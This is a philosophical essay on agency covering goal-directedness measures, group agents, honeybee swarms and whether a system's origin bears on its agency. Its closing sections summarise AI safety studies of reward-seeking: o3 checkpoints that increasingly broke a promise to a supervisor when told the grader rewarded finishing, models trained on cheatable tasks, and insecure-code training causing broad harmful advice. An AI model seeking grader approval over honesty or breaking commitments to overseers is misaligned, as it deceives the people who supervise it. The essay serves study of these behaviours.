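A yes-or-no definition of agency doesn't distinguish between systems that adapt in very different ways. In a later post, *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues use categories from Dennett to sort adaptation by how it happens. A species can evolve warmer fur over many generations, while a person who notices the cold can put on a coat. Other creatures learn from experience, and some learn from others. The post places language models in this last group because people can teach them things in a prompt. Treating evolution and training as slow forms of adaptation brings an agent's origin into the account, but doesn't settle which part of the process is the agent.

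*Measuring Goal-Directedness* takes a different approach, which works on a frozen policy as it is. In its version of the mouse example, the floor isn't slippery, the cheese is equally likely to be on either side, and the mouse can see it. Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. MacDermott and colleagues compare how well two hypotheses predict its moves. One is that the mouse wants the cheese but is only fairly good at getting it. The other is that it moves at random. They measure each hypothesis by the average logarithm of the probability that it gave to what the mouse did:

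Wants the cheese: 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50

Moves at random: ln 0.5 = −0.69

The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness towards the cheese. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, and one that moved at random would score 0. These scores would be the same if the mouse could no longer learn.

They would also be the same for a mouse that avoided the cheese equally often, because the measure doesn't distinguish seeking a result from avoiding it. If someone reversed the floor so that a perfect but frozen mouse always slid away from the cheese, its score would still be 0.69, although it would never reach the cheese. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their measure covers only the conditions in which they observe the system, and suggest that changing those conditions, as Kenton and colleagues do, might separate real goals from apparent ones. Unlike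 the measure, which shows how well a goal predicts what a system does now, the causal test shows whether the system would keep pursuing that goal by other means.

The measure also depends on what the goal is about. Any deterministic policy gets the highest possible score if producing its own actions counts as a goal. So MacDermott and colleagues think that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes would reveal little. A better target is some effect of the text, such as whether a program passes its tests.

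Chai and Railton (2026), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, make learning one of seven dimensions of agency, along with others such as representing the environment, having goals and planning. A motion-sensitive light switch has only the most basic kind of agency, because its response to a stimulus is fixed. A robotic vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room and checks for dust scores somewhat higher, and they see little reason to deny that it is a limited kind of agent. On this view, freezing a system's settings removes part of its agency and may leave the rest. For a frozen robot that plans its way around a chair, this is a better fit than Kenton and colleagues' general verdict.

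### Agency relative to a frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that agency can only be measured relative to a reference frame, a set of prior choices about where the system ends, what counts as the source of its actions, which goals are meaningful, and which changes in behaviour count as adapting. They think each choice is arbitrary. For instance, a fixed policy that goes left when it sees a wall and right when it sees a door adapts in the sense that its output varies with its input, but not in the sense that its response to the same input changes.

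Abel and colleagues are right that these choices affect the result, as the thermometer and the prompt both show, but it is less clear that the choices are always arbitrary. They take their conditions largely from Barandiaran and colleagues, who hold that an agent draws its own boundary. Abel and colleagues argue that the boundary depends on the observer, since one could count a person's stick as part of the person, or count only the last few layers of a neural network as the agent. These are good examples, but they don't show that a cell's membrane is just one of many equally good places to draw the boundary. The argument is more persuasive for software, which has no membrane.

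Depending on a frame is also different from depending on origin. A passenger's speed depends on whether one measures it against the train or the ground, but not on where the passenger got on. Similarly, once an observer decides to consider only the robot and only changes from today onwards, whether the robot will learn to use a rewired gripper is a matter of fact. Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a frame, though they suggest that one might prefer the frame that gives the best predictions or explanations. By that standard, the frame should include a robot's training if someone is going to retrain it, and the same frame should be used for the twin whose settings came from luck if someone is going to retrain the twin too.

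## Groups as agents, evolved and organised

A group agent is a collective that is itself an agent, over and above the agency of its members. Unlike a cell or a robot, a company has no obvious boundary, and most of its working parts are people with goals of their own. Sceptics doubt that group agents exist. They take "Microsoft intends to increase its profits" as shorthand for what its managers or shareholders intend. If they are right, a company has no agency that could depend on how it came to exist.

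### Three judges and a contract

The usual reply to the sceptic starts from an example about a court, which Townsend (2013) discusses in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*. The defendant is liable if a contract prohibited a certain act (call this p) and the defendant did it (q), and otherwise not. Three judges vote on each question:

| | Did a contract prohibit the act? (p) | Did the defendant do it? (q) | Is the defendant liable? (p and q) |
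|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but the majorities accept p and accept q while rejecting "p and q". A court with these views couldn't act on them, because they imply both that it should award damages and that it shouldn't.

One might hope that a better voting procedure would solve this. In 2002 List and Pettit proved that no procedure can meet all of these conditions:

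1. It works for any combination of views the members might hold, as long as each member is consistent and takes a position on every question.
2. Every member counts equally, so it doesn't matter who holds which views.
3. The group's view on a proposition depends only on the members' views on that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.
4. The group takes a position on every question too, and its views are consistent and include whatever follows from them.

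The result holds for any group of two or more people who have to judge p, q and "p and q", along with the negation of each.

The court example shows why. Under conditions 2 and 3, the court's position on a proposition can depend only on how many judges accept it, and the same number must have the same effect for every proposition. Two judges accept p, two accept q, and two accept that p and q are not both true. If two votes are enough, the court accepts all three claims, which cannot all be true. Otherwise it accepts none of them, and since it has to take a position on everything, it must accept "p and q" while denying p, which is also a contradiction.

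So a group must give something up to be consistent. Pettit describes a simple kind of group agent, taken from Thomas Hobbes, that gives up equality by letting one spokesperson decide for everyone. A court can instead give up condition 3 by voting only on p and q and deducing the rest from those votes. It then finds that a contract prohibited the act and that the defendant did it, so it holds the defendant liable, although two of the three judges think the defendant is not liable.

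When a group decides three or more premises by separate majority votes, it can reach a conclusion that none of its members accepts. Suppose a company has decided to open a shop in a town only if the rent is low, demand is high and staff are available. Each of its three directors doubts a different condition. Two of the three accept each condition, so the company opens the shop, although every director thinks that one condition is not met.

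Deciding by premises can be too rigid. When someone's beliefs lead to an absurd conclusion, it may be more sensible to drop one of the beliefs than to accept the conclusion, and a group should be able to do the same. Pettit's solution is a straw vote, in which the members vote provisionally on each question and check whether the result fits their earlier votes. If it doesn't, they discuss which vote to reverse. The judges could restore consistency by reversing the vote on p, on q or on liability, and the votes don't determine which. If nobody will give way, the group fails and may have to dissolve.

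A group's view on a question is therefore not always a tally of its members' views, but that doesn't make the group an agent. Pettit imagines strangers on a beach who form a human chain to rescue a drowning child. They act together, but nothing about how they are organised settles what the group would have done if there had been a life raft. A company, by contrast, has procedures for working out what to do when circumstances change. Pettit and Schweikard write in *Joint actions and group agents* that people can act jointly to achieve any sort of result, but to form a group agent they have to construct a centre of attitudes and action that is reasonably consistent and rational.

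### Whether explanation needs group agents

List goes further and applies his argument from explanation to groups, concluding that some really are agents. Social scientists can't explain what some groups do without treating them as agents, so they are provisionally justified in believing that these groups are agents. Political scientists, for example, modelled the Cold War as a game between two players, the United States and the Soviet Union. List adds that a profit-maximising firm may fit the economist's idea of a self-interested, rational agent better than any human being does.

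The argument covers only groups whose behaviour is easier to explain by treating the group as an agent. The pedestrians on a street don't qualify, and neither do workers on strike, because each worker's own reasons explain what happens. A group whose members disagree still qualifies, as long as observers need to treat it as an agent to explain what it does as a whole.

In *Redundant Group Agency*, Moen objects that members often have reason to lie about their views. Suppose the court decides by premises, and Judge B cares only about the verdict. B believes that a contract prohibited the act but that the defendant didn't do it. If B votes honestly, the court will find the defendant liable, so B votes "no" on the contract too. The court then finds that there was no such contract, although two of its three judges believe there was. Anyone who predicted this finding from the evidence the judges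 found convincing would have been wrong, because they also needed to know what B wanted.

Moen's objection shows that it can be a mistake to treat a group as a single reasoner when predicting what it will come to believe. The objection is less of a problem for explanations of what the group does next. The court dismisses the claim because of its official finding, not because of what the judges privately believe. Individual people also form beliefs in irrational ways, such as wishful thinking, and then act on them.

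A sceptic can still say that group agents are not strictly indispensable, because a long enough account of individuals would explain everything. Dennett's reply about the stockbroker applies here too. A company might match a rival's price cut after any of a thousand meetings, and the rival can expect this without knowing which manager will argue for what. An account of individuals would explain the actual meeting but leave out what all the possible meetings have in common. That seems enough for a provisional justification, which is all List claims.

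If this is why we should believe in group agents, how a group began has no special importance. The rival's prediction works equally well whether the company started as a family business, a merger or a government department.

### Joint intention and acquiescence

Some philosophers think that a group agent has to come from its members' shared intentions. Townsend reports that, on List and Pettit's definition, a joint intention requires four things. Each member intends that they together promote some goal, and each intends to do their own part. Each has these intentions because they believe the others do, and all of this is common knowledge among them.

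Two friends who start a bakery would probably meet these conditions, but in *Group Agency* (2011) List and Pettit allow that a group agent could exist without a joint intention. For example, Lewis-Martin (2022), in *What kinds of groups are group agents?*, takes up Hans Jonas's idea of "goal-blind" workers. An organiser divides a project into small tasks, and the workers know their own tasks but not what they add up to.

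In 2023 Pettit added the condition that all members of a human group, "founders or latecomers", intentionally acquiesce in what the group requires of them and of the others. They need only do so intentionally in a weak sense. A climber who knows that mountains are dangerous intentionally risks her health in this sense, even though she wishes there were no risk. Likewise, people who take a job only for the wages intentionally help to run the company, as long as they foresee that their work will do so. Their help needn't be voluntary either, since the alternative may be starvation. Goal-blind workers who don't foresee this effect of their work would hardly count as members for Pettit.

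He contrasts human groups with ant colonies and beehives, which he also counts as agents. Individual ants and bees are agents too, but he thinks they contribute to the colony more or less mechanically, without discretion.

Pettit's requirement of acquiescence concerns how a group works now, not how it came to exist, although it resembles the consent of people who sign a founding contract. A company whose present staff work under hypnosis would fail the requirement even if its founders all consented freely. If chance assembled a duplicate of an ordinary company, including staff willing to do their jobs, the duplicate would meet the requirement despite having no past.

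Registration and ownership depend on the past, so the duplicate company wouldn't legally be a company, and it wouldn't own the offices its staff are sitting in. Its employees would remember signing contracts that they never signed. But if a supplier raised its prices, the duplicate would look for a cheaper one just as the original would, and this kind of behaviour makes a company look like an agent.

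Acquiescence is also a doubtful requirement for group agency, even in human groups. Pettit requires it because people think of what they do for a group as something they can answer for, not as a reflex. That is true of most people, but it describes how human groups get their members to cooperate, not what makes a group an agent. If the hypnotised company still responded sensibly to its rivals, it would work much like an ant colony, which Pettit already accepts as an agent.

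### Agency as a product of effort

Rovane (2014) makes what sounds like a much stronger claim about origin, that the rational unity of an agent, whether a person or a group, is always a product of effort and will.

Rovane's main example is her own philosophy department at Columbia, which had to decide what to require of its doctoral students. She wanted no requirements beyond the dissertation. Others wanted exams, or courses in logic, or one or two foreign languages. If they had voted on each requirement, the result might have been incoherent, because people who vote the same way often have different reasons. Instead, Rovane says, they had to pool all the considerations and work out together what followed from them. When the members of a department do this, they reason from the department's point of view rather than their own.

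Rovane thinks individual people become agents in the same way. Young children act on whatever impulse they have at the time. They become unified agents by taking on projects, such as saving money, that make them weigh what they want now against what they will want later. A teenager who lives in a traditional immigrant home and attends an elite school may reason from one point of view at home and another in class, and never combine the two. In that case, Rovane says, one human being is the site of two agents.

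Rovane's examples support the claim that an agent's unity takes effort to maintain, but they don't show that it must have come from past effort. The department is one agent as long as its members keep trying to make its decisions fit together, and if they stopped, their past efforts wouldn't help. On this weaker claim, a chance duplicate of the department in the middle of the same meeting would also be one agent, because its members would be trying just as hard. The word "product", read literally, makes the account historical, so that Swampman is not an agent in his first second because his beliefs fit together by luck. The examples do show that biology doesn't settle where one agent ends and another begins.

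Her claim also applies only to agents that can deliberate and give reasons for what they do, and minimal agency requires much less. Lewis-Martin complains that a theory modelled on human reasoning leaves out groups of bees and ants without explanation.

### Whether a group can make itself

Pettit says that group agents are "made, not born", and that a set of people turns itself into one by starting to reason collectively. Townsend argues that this account is circular. Collective reasoning seems to be something that only a group agent can do, so the group would already have to be an agent to turn itself into one.

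Townsend looks for the circularity in two places, the first being the pressure that is supposed to make people reason as a group. In one example, a television station asks three viewers whether to replace one of two programmes with Olympic diving. Most say yes, but most oppose dropping the first programme, and most oppose dropping the second. The pattern is like the judges', but the viewers have no problem to solve, because they merely disagree and nobody expects a random sample of viewers to be consistent as a whole. So it seems that only a collective that is already a unit can be under pressure to be consistent.

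Townsend thinks Pettit can answer this. Judges, unlike viewers, have a joint intention to get something done, and each can see that inconsistent findings would get in the way. That gives each judge a reason to want consistency before any group agent exists.

Townsend thinks Pettit fails in the other place, the response to the pressure. When a group takes a straw vote and revises its views, the reasoning belongs to the group, and its members serve somewhat like its brain cells. Townsend doubts that people can intend to play such a part, because intending something means planning an action of one's own.

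This underestimates what people can intend. A rower can decide before a race to pull whenever the cox calls, whatever she thinks of the timing, and then do it. Three people can agree, each for their own reasons, to check every new vote against the earlier ones. They don't need to be a group agent already to adopt that rule, just as engineers don't need to be robots to build one. The group agent comes into existence as the rule starts to govern what they do, and there may be no exact moment when this happens.

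Townsend tentatively suggests that a group becomes an agent partly because others recognise it as one. This fits banks and governments, which can do little unless others trust what they say, but it fits a secret cartel badly. If five firms fixed prices through a hidden committee that adjusted its plans as the market changed, the committee would seem to be pursuing a goal even though no outsider knew it existed. Recognition is more plausible as a condition for having rights and duties than for having goals.

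The circularity objection concerns only one account of how human groups become agents. Bees don't decide to form colonies, so if a colony is an agent, a group can become an agent without making itself one.

### How honeybees choose a nest

When a honeybee colony outgrows its hive, the old queen leaves with many of the workers. The swarm settles nearby, often on a branch, while scouts look for a new home. A scout that finds a suitable hollow tree flies back and dances to show the others where the tree is. Swarms usually pick the best available site, and *Independence and interdependence in collective decision making* (List, Elsholtz and Seeley 2008) uses a computer model to explain how.

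They start from a theorem about human voting that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose three people each have a 70 per cent chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly. If they judge independently, the chance that the majority is right is:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784

If two of them copy the third, the chance falls back to 0.7. Bees constantly follow one another's dances, even though copying seems to waste information.

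In the model, a simulated scout is either dancing for a site or free to visit one. The chance that a free scout visits site j next is:

p_j = (1 − λ)π_j + λf_j

Here π_j is the chance of finding site j without help, f_j is the share of scouts now dancing for it, and λ, from 0 to 1, is how far scouts rely on the dances. If π_j is 0.05, f_j is 0.3 and λ is 0.8, the chance of a visit is 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.25, five times what it would be without the dances.

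Another setting controls whether a scout that reaches a site inspects it and dances for longer if it is good, or imitates other dancers regardless of the site's quality.

List and colleagues found that the swarm was most reliable when scouts relied heavily on dances to decide where to look but judged the site for themselves. Scouts tended to stay divided if they ignored the dances, and could all agree on a poor site if they followed the dances without judging it for themselves.

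The combination works because recruitment widens the better site's lead, and one scout's mistake does little harm when each recruit checks the site again. Suppose scouts dance twice as long for a dry hollow as for a damp one. If equal numbers have visited each, about twice as many are dancing for the dry one at any moment, so it attracts about twice as many recruits. These recruits also dance twice as long for it, and the lead grows to roughly four to one, then eight to one. In *Independence and interdependence in the nest-site choice by honeybee swarms*, Galla (2010) simplified the model to analyse it mathematically with tools from statistical physics.

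A hiring committee could follow much the same rule. Its members would use each other's recommendations to choose which applications to read, but read them without being told what the others thought. The same equation applies whether the rule came from natural selection or a staff handbook. A theory designed for juries explains swarms well, and committees can usefully apply the swarm model to their own decisions.

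This doesn't yet show that a swarm is an agent. Strangers guessing an ox's weight can pool information very accurately, but their average guess isn't anybody's action. The swarm has a better claim to agency because it acts on its choice by flying to the site, and it would have flown elsewhere if the scouts had found somewhere better. Its task is also easier than the three judges' because, in the model, it only has to choose a site and makes no findings on other questions that the choice could contradict.

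### Unity of purpose

The philosopher Samir Okasha argues in *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018) that biologists can reasonably treat something as an agent only if it has unity of purpose, which means that its evolved traits all contribute to a single overall goal. An organism usually has this unity because its eyes, legs and stomach all help it to survive and reproduce, but a group often lacks it because its members compete with one another.

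Even a honeybee colony doesn't fully meet this criterion. Workers can't mate, but they can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. Each worker could therefore spread her genes by raising her own sons instead of helping the queen. Workers largely prevent this by eating most of the eggs that other workers lay. The queen mates with many males, so most workers are half-sisters, and a worker is more closely related to the queen's sons than to a half-sister's.

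Companies have the same problem. A salesperson on commission may promise customers things that the factory can't deliver. Companies respond with audits, bonuses and dismissals, which serve a similar purpose to eating eggs. People designed some of these measures, but others may be common only because companies without them went bankrupt, so the line between organised and evolved groups isn't sharp.

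Okasha's condition is meant to tell biologists when they may treat evolved things as agents. It mentions evolved traits, so as a general definition of agency it would exclude companies and Swampman. But the reason for the condition has nothing to do with evolution. If a thing's parts work towards different ends, no single goal will explain what the whole does. This applies to a company whose departments work against each other and to a colony full of egg-laying workers. Kinship helps to explain why a colony's members work together, and wages help to explain why a company's do, but the reason for the condition is the same whatever the cause.

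### Groups that keep themselves going

Lewis-Martin thinks that most theories of group agency skip the earlier question of what makes a group a single thing. He answers it by applying Barandiaran and colleagues' individuality condition to groups. In a company, for example, staff make products, selling them brings in money, and the money pays the staff, so each process keeps the others going.

This gives a way to say what is part of a company. A plant needs sunlight, but the sun isn't part of the plant, because the plant does nothing to keep the sun shining. Lewis-Martin says that customers are likewise outside a business, although it can't survive without them. Property law helps make the company possible and minimum-wage law limits what it can do, but neither is part of it. A self-service checkout can be part of a company, because being part of one depends on the work a thing does, not what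 it is made of.

He uses this to criticise the philosopher Raimo Tuomela, who holds that a group agent exists because people collectively accept that it does. In Tuomela's example, John and Jane form a group agent when they jointly intend to paint their house. Lewis-Martin objects that most employees of a large corporation have never accepted its overall aims and may not know what they are. Staff often strike because their aims differ from the company's. He also says that nothing fundamental changed at Apple when Steve Jobs died.

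The account is origin-neutral because it requires only that the processes sustain one another now. A colony that evolved, a firm that two friends founded and a firm that came together by chance could all meet this requirement.

The self-maintenance criterion may count too many groups as agents, though. Lewis-Martin says that a reading group is merely the sum of its members. But people return to a good reading group because they enjoyed the last meeting, and the meetings are enjoyable because people return. Each process sustains the other, and neither would last alone. To exclude the reading group, he has to add a condition that isn't about self-maintenance, namely that a real group agent sets the agenda whatever its members think.

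If the account also derives a group's goals from self-maintenance, it leaves out too much as well. Suppose a government sets up a commission to investigate a railway accident. The commission hears witnesses, changes its plans when new documents turn up, publishes its report and closes. It does nothing to keep itself going, because the government pays for it and it is meant to be temporary. Yet it pursues a goal in light of what it learns, and in a more organised way than many companies do.

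### Firms as artificial intelligence

List suggests that group agents are a special case of artificial intelligence, with people in place of electronic hardware. He borrows "social software", the logician Rohit Parikh's term for procedures, such as voting systems, that people carry out much as a computer runs a program. A firm and an AI system both combine information from several sources, update their beliefs, and have to remain consistent as a whole.

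The comparison works well for judgment aggregation. Suppose a driverless car has three detectors and should brake if the thing ahead is a person and is moving into the road. If the car's software takes a majority vote of the detectors on each question separately, including whether to brake, the results can be that there is a person, that the person is moving into the road, and that there is no reason to brake. The impossibility result applies to the detectors as it does to the judges, whether or not the detectors are agents. An engineer could solve the problem in the same way, by having the detectors vote only on the premises, and wouldn't need their consent.

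But List points out that people make up a group agent, whereas they usually only cause an AI system to exist. A company's attitudes depend on facts about its members, which is why theorists needed the impossibility result to show that the company's view isn't just the members' views added up. An AI system's attitudes depend on what is going on inside the system and don't require its designers' continued involvement.

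The phrase "made by people" describes a robot's past, but it describes both a company's past and what the company consists of today. If everyone who built a robot died, the robot could carry on, but a company with no staff and no automation would stop immediately. The argument that designed things have only derived goals is therefore harder to test on a company, because one can replace the people but can't remove them to see whether the goal remains. If all the founders and original employees have left, and the company still pursues a goal that its present staff dislike, the goal doesn't seem to belong to any of those people.

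Unlike a robot's wheels, a firm's members are themselves agents. They can quit, lie about their views or go on strike, so the firm needs them to acquiesce.

This difference is already less clear than it was when List wrote. Developers now run teams of language-model agents that divide up a task and check one another's work. If the members are agents, the team consists of agents, as a firm does, even though a company trained them all and they did not choose to join. Whether the team works more like a firm or a hive depends on how much discretion its members have. A researcher could test this by giving one member an instruction that conflicts with the team's task and seeing whether it objects.

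## Origin as evidence of agency

Even if agency doesn't depend on how a thing came to exist, we can learn a lot about whether it is an agent from its origin, just as we can learn about a patient's immunity from a vaccination record. The labels "evolved" and "designed" don't help much, because natural selection produced moss as well as honeybees, and engineers make corkscrews as well as Mars rovers. It helps more to know what the process rewarded, and under what conditions.

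### What selection leads one to expect

Suppose engineers train one robot to tidy a single room where the socks always lie in the same three places. They train a second robot in a thousand rooms, where the furniture and the positions of the socks vary. The first robot can get a perfect score by repeating a fixed series of movements. No fixed series would work in more than a few of the thousand rooms, so if the second robot does well, something in it probably registers where the socks are and steers it towards them. Anyone who knows how the robots were trained has a reason, before watching either, to think the second is more likely to be an agent.

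The conditions have to vary in the right way, though. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) mentions a program that was rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game but learned to run to the right instead. The coin was always at the right-hand end during training, so both habits scored equally well. Someone who knew only what the reward was for would have guessed the wrong goal.

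In a 2021 forum post, *Selection Theorems*, the researcher John Wentworth proposed looking for general results of this kind. A selection theorem would show what kinds of agents a process tends to favour across a broad class of environments. The process could be natural selection, the training of a neural network, or competition for profit. *Understanding Selection Theorems* explains that selection pressure need not be biological, since researchers scrap some designs and keep others, and traders who do badly go bankrupt.

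Betting gives a simple example. Suppose traders can repeatedly stake part of their money on a bet that doubles the stake with probability 0.6 and loses it with probability 0.4. If a trader always stakes a fraction f of what they have, the logarithm of their wealth grows on average by this much per round:

0.6 × ln(1 + f) + 0.4 × ln(1 − f)

The average growth in the logarithm of wealth per round is highest, at about 0.02, when the fraction staked, f, is 0.2. After 100 rounds at that stake, a typical trader has about seven and a half times the original sum. At f = 0.5 the average is about −0.034, and a typical trader has about 3 per cent of the original sum left after 100 rounds. The richest traders after thousands of rounds should therefore be people who stake about a fifth each time, as if they were trying to maximise the average logarithm of their wealth.

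But a trader who stakes a fifth out of superstition does just as well as one who has worked it out. The calculation predicts what the survivors do much better than it predicts how they decide to do it. Wentworth also asks about internal structure, such as what form an agent's goals and its model of the world take, and this is harder to establish. Control theorists have long known that an ideal controller can work by keeping a running summary of its observations, but that doesn't show that every successful controller must contain one. Evidence from selection is therefore more useful to someone who defines agency by behaviour than to List, whose definition also requires certain internal states.

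### Imitation as a rival explanation

Some processes reward resemblance to agents instead of success. Knowing that a system came from such a process weakens the case for calling it an agent:

1. Agent-like behaviour is evidence of agency when agency is the best explanation of it.
2. If a process trained a system to imitate agents, imitation is a rival explanation of its agent-like behaviour.
3. So the same behaviour is weaker evidence of agency in that system than in one with no such training.

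Suppose an office program writes, "I really want to get this finished today." Before reading this, an observer gave it a 10 per cent chance of being an agent, or odds of 1 to 9. Suppose also that an agent in its position would write something like this 80 per cent of the time. If nothing in the program's history had pushed it towards sounding like a person, a non-agent might write it 1 per cent of the time. The sentence then multiplies the odds by 80, and the probability of agency rises to about 90 per cent. If engineers had trained the program to imitate office emails, a non-agent might write the sentence 60 per cent of the time. The sentence then multiplies the odds by only 1.33 (0.8/0.6), and the probability rises to 13 per cent.

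The probability still doesn't fall below 10 per cent, because training to imitate removes most of the sentence's value as evidence for agency but doesn't make it evidence against it.

The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Jeremy Pober make a similar argument about consciousness. They hold that we should assume by default that aliens who behaved in sophisticated ways were conscious, because otherwise humans would be implausibly lucky to be conscious when the aliens were not. They think this default lapses for robots designed to mimic the outward signs of human consciousness. Even if an alien and a robot behaved equally impressively, we could therefore have reason to attribute consciousness to the alien but not, for now, to the robot, because the robot's design offers another explanation for its behaviour. The argument uses origin only as evidence and leaves open whether the robot is conscious.

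*Perfect AI Mimicry and the Epistemology of Consciousness* (2025) defends the opposite view, that it is inconsistent to treat a perfect mimic differently from a person if the two perform identically on every empirical measure. This would be right if performance were the only evidence. But how a system was made is also an empirical matter, and it can be consistent to draw different conclusions from the same performance when the other evidence differs. For example, a teacher who finds the answer sheet in one student's bag will draw different conclusions from two identical exam papers.

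*Agnosticism About Artificial Consciousness* (2024) goes further than Schwitzgebel and Pober's argument and defends the view that language models are not conscious, whatever they say about themselves. The mimicry argument alone can't support this view, which also requires a reason to think that language models were unlikely to be conscious to begin with.

The argument applies only partly to agency. It works well for a system's statements about itself, since a program can produce "I want" without wanting anything, much as a hoverfly has a wasp's stripes without its sting. Goal pursuit is harder to fake, because much of it consists of getting things done. To imitate someone finding their way out of a maze that is new to them both, a machine has to get out of the maze too.

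Imitation might even require agency. Suppose engineers train a network to predict the moves of strong chess players. Most games soon reach a position that nobody has played before, so the network can't look up what a strong player did there. One way to predict the move is to work out which moves are good, and a network that does this contains something that finds ways to win. The same could be true of a network that predicts how people fix programs or plan journeys. If so, imitation and agency are not competing explanations of what the network does, because it imitates well by pursuing goals.

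A sceptic can reply that the network's goal is still to match the player, and that only the player has the goal of winning. The network's mistakes help to settle this. Butlin's supervised copy learned to jump into the pit because the original did, and a network whose only goal is to match a weak player should likewise blunder where the player would. If it starts avoiding those blunders when matching no longer brings any reward, it looks more like it is trying to win. But a network that keeps blundering on purpose would have to work out which blunder the player would make, and it may be pursuing the goal of a good match. Either way, the better the imitation holds up in new situations, the harder it is to explain without some kind of goal. Block's look-up table could in principle imitate the player this well without a goal, but nobody could build one.

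### What training history has predicted

A system's history of reward can be good evidence that it pursues some goal without showing which one. Suppose an automatic grader rewards a language model for repairing programs. The model might come to aim at working programs or at whatever it believes the grader will approve, and the two aims usually lead to the same behaviour. Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and lets its beliefs about the grader guide what it does.

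To measure this, they took four saved versions of OpenAI's o3 model from successive stages of one reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. They changed what each version believed by training copies of it on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. For instance, one copy read that the grader prefers double quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership prefers single ones, while another copy read the reverse. The difference between the copies shows whose preference wins:

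gap = (rate of double quotes when the grader prefers them) − (rate when leadership prefers them)

Both copies need to read about a conflict between what different parties want. In early trials with documents about only one party, models tended to assume that the others wanted the same thing, so a model that adopted the grader's style might have been trying to please users.

Højmark and colleagues did this for three matters of coding style and every pairing of four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law. They retrained 36 copies of each version and compared them on 14 sets of coding tasks. They used log-odds so that habits already close to 0 or 100 per cent could still count. In pairings with the grader, the average gap in its favour grew between the early and late versions. In the other pairings the gap changed comparatively little, so the later versions hadn't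 simply become more responsive to any authority they had read about.

They also tested honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and then could complete its task only by breaking the promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise after reading that the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke it after reading that the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
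| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In each case, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as having the opposite preference. The late version was also much more sensitive than the early one in a task that tempted it to falsify reports.

So knowing how far training had gone helped predict what would guide the model's behaviour. The growth was clear on short programming problems and the promise task, but smaller and less consistent on two of the other main sets of tasks. Højmark and colleagues also checked whether later versions absorbed the documents better or had more time to recall them while reasoning, and found that neither explained the change.

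The result doesn't seem to hold for every model with similar training. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate it with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with automatic checks, but didn't find the effect. Perhaps Olmo had too little of this training or the wrong mix of tasks, but knowing that a model learned from an automatic grader is evidently not enough to predict reward-seeking.

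One theory is that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. Suppose training covers 100 kinds of task, each with its own trick for getting reward. Each trick is reinforced only when its own kind of task comes up, but a habit of working out what the grader wants can be reinforced in all 100. *Physics of RL*, a forum post, explores this with a toy mathematical model. In the model, enough variety can make reward-seeking reasoning dominant even if it starts out very rare. Plotting the variety needed against how common the reasoning is at the start gives a roughly straight line on logarithmic scales. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, develops a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It also predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies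 that work across tasks, such as seeking reward.

A trait can also spread without earning any reward itself. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies this with the Price equation, which biologists use to track how selection changes the average level of a trait. When training only changes how often a model gives each response, the equation is:

change in the trait's average = Cov(w, s) / (average of w)

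Here s is 1 if a response has the trait and 0 if it doesn't, w is the factor by which training multiplies that response's weight, and Cov is the covariance of s and w, which is positive when they tend to be high together. Suppose half of a model's attempts at a task include a cheerful remark, and training multiplies the weight of successful attempts by 1.5 and of failures by 0.5. If 80 per cent of the cheerful attempts succeed and 40 per cent of the others do, the average of w is 1.3 for the cheerful attempts, 0.9 for the others, and 1.1 overall. The covariance is 0.1, so the share of cheerful attempts rises by 0.1/1.1, from 50 to about 59 per cent, even though training did not reward cheerfulness itself.

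*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* includes a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each. The reward depended only on the quality of the action, but traits positively correlated with quality became more common and traits negatively correlated with it became rarer. To predict a system's goals, an observer therefore has to know what accompanied success during training as well as what was rewarded.

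What a system was like before training also matters. Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, predicts an AI system's motivations by combining what training selects for with how likely each pattern of thought was at the start, much as Bayes' rule combines evidence with a prior probability. This suggests that in language models, learning to predict human text may supply many patterns of goal pursuit, and reward may then make some of them more common. The mimicry argument is weakest for behaviour that later training kept because it worked.

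Training may affect a model only in situations that resemble the training. According to the Astral Codex Ten blog post *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of the company's Claude model on the worst tasks they could find, many of which rewarded cheating. It cheated readily on similar tasks, but was no worse than the ordinary model at refusing to help with a terrorist plot. It became worse at refusing when the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader visible. By contrast, when Owain Evans and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code in 2025, it began giving harmful advice on unrelated subjects. An observer who knew only that each model had learned to do something bad in a narrow setting would have struggled to predict how far the behavior would spread.

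### When tests make the history redundant

On an origin-neutral account, a system's origin can stop mattering as evidence once good tests show that the system is an agent, just as a vaccination record stops mattering once a good blood test shows that the patient is immune. If tests show that a robot finds other routes to its goal when someone blocks the usual one, or changes its methods when its actions start to have different effects, then learning that it is a product of imitation, practice or luck should hardly change anyone's mind about whether it is an agent.

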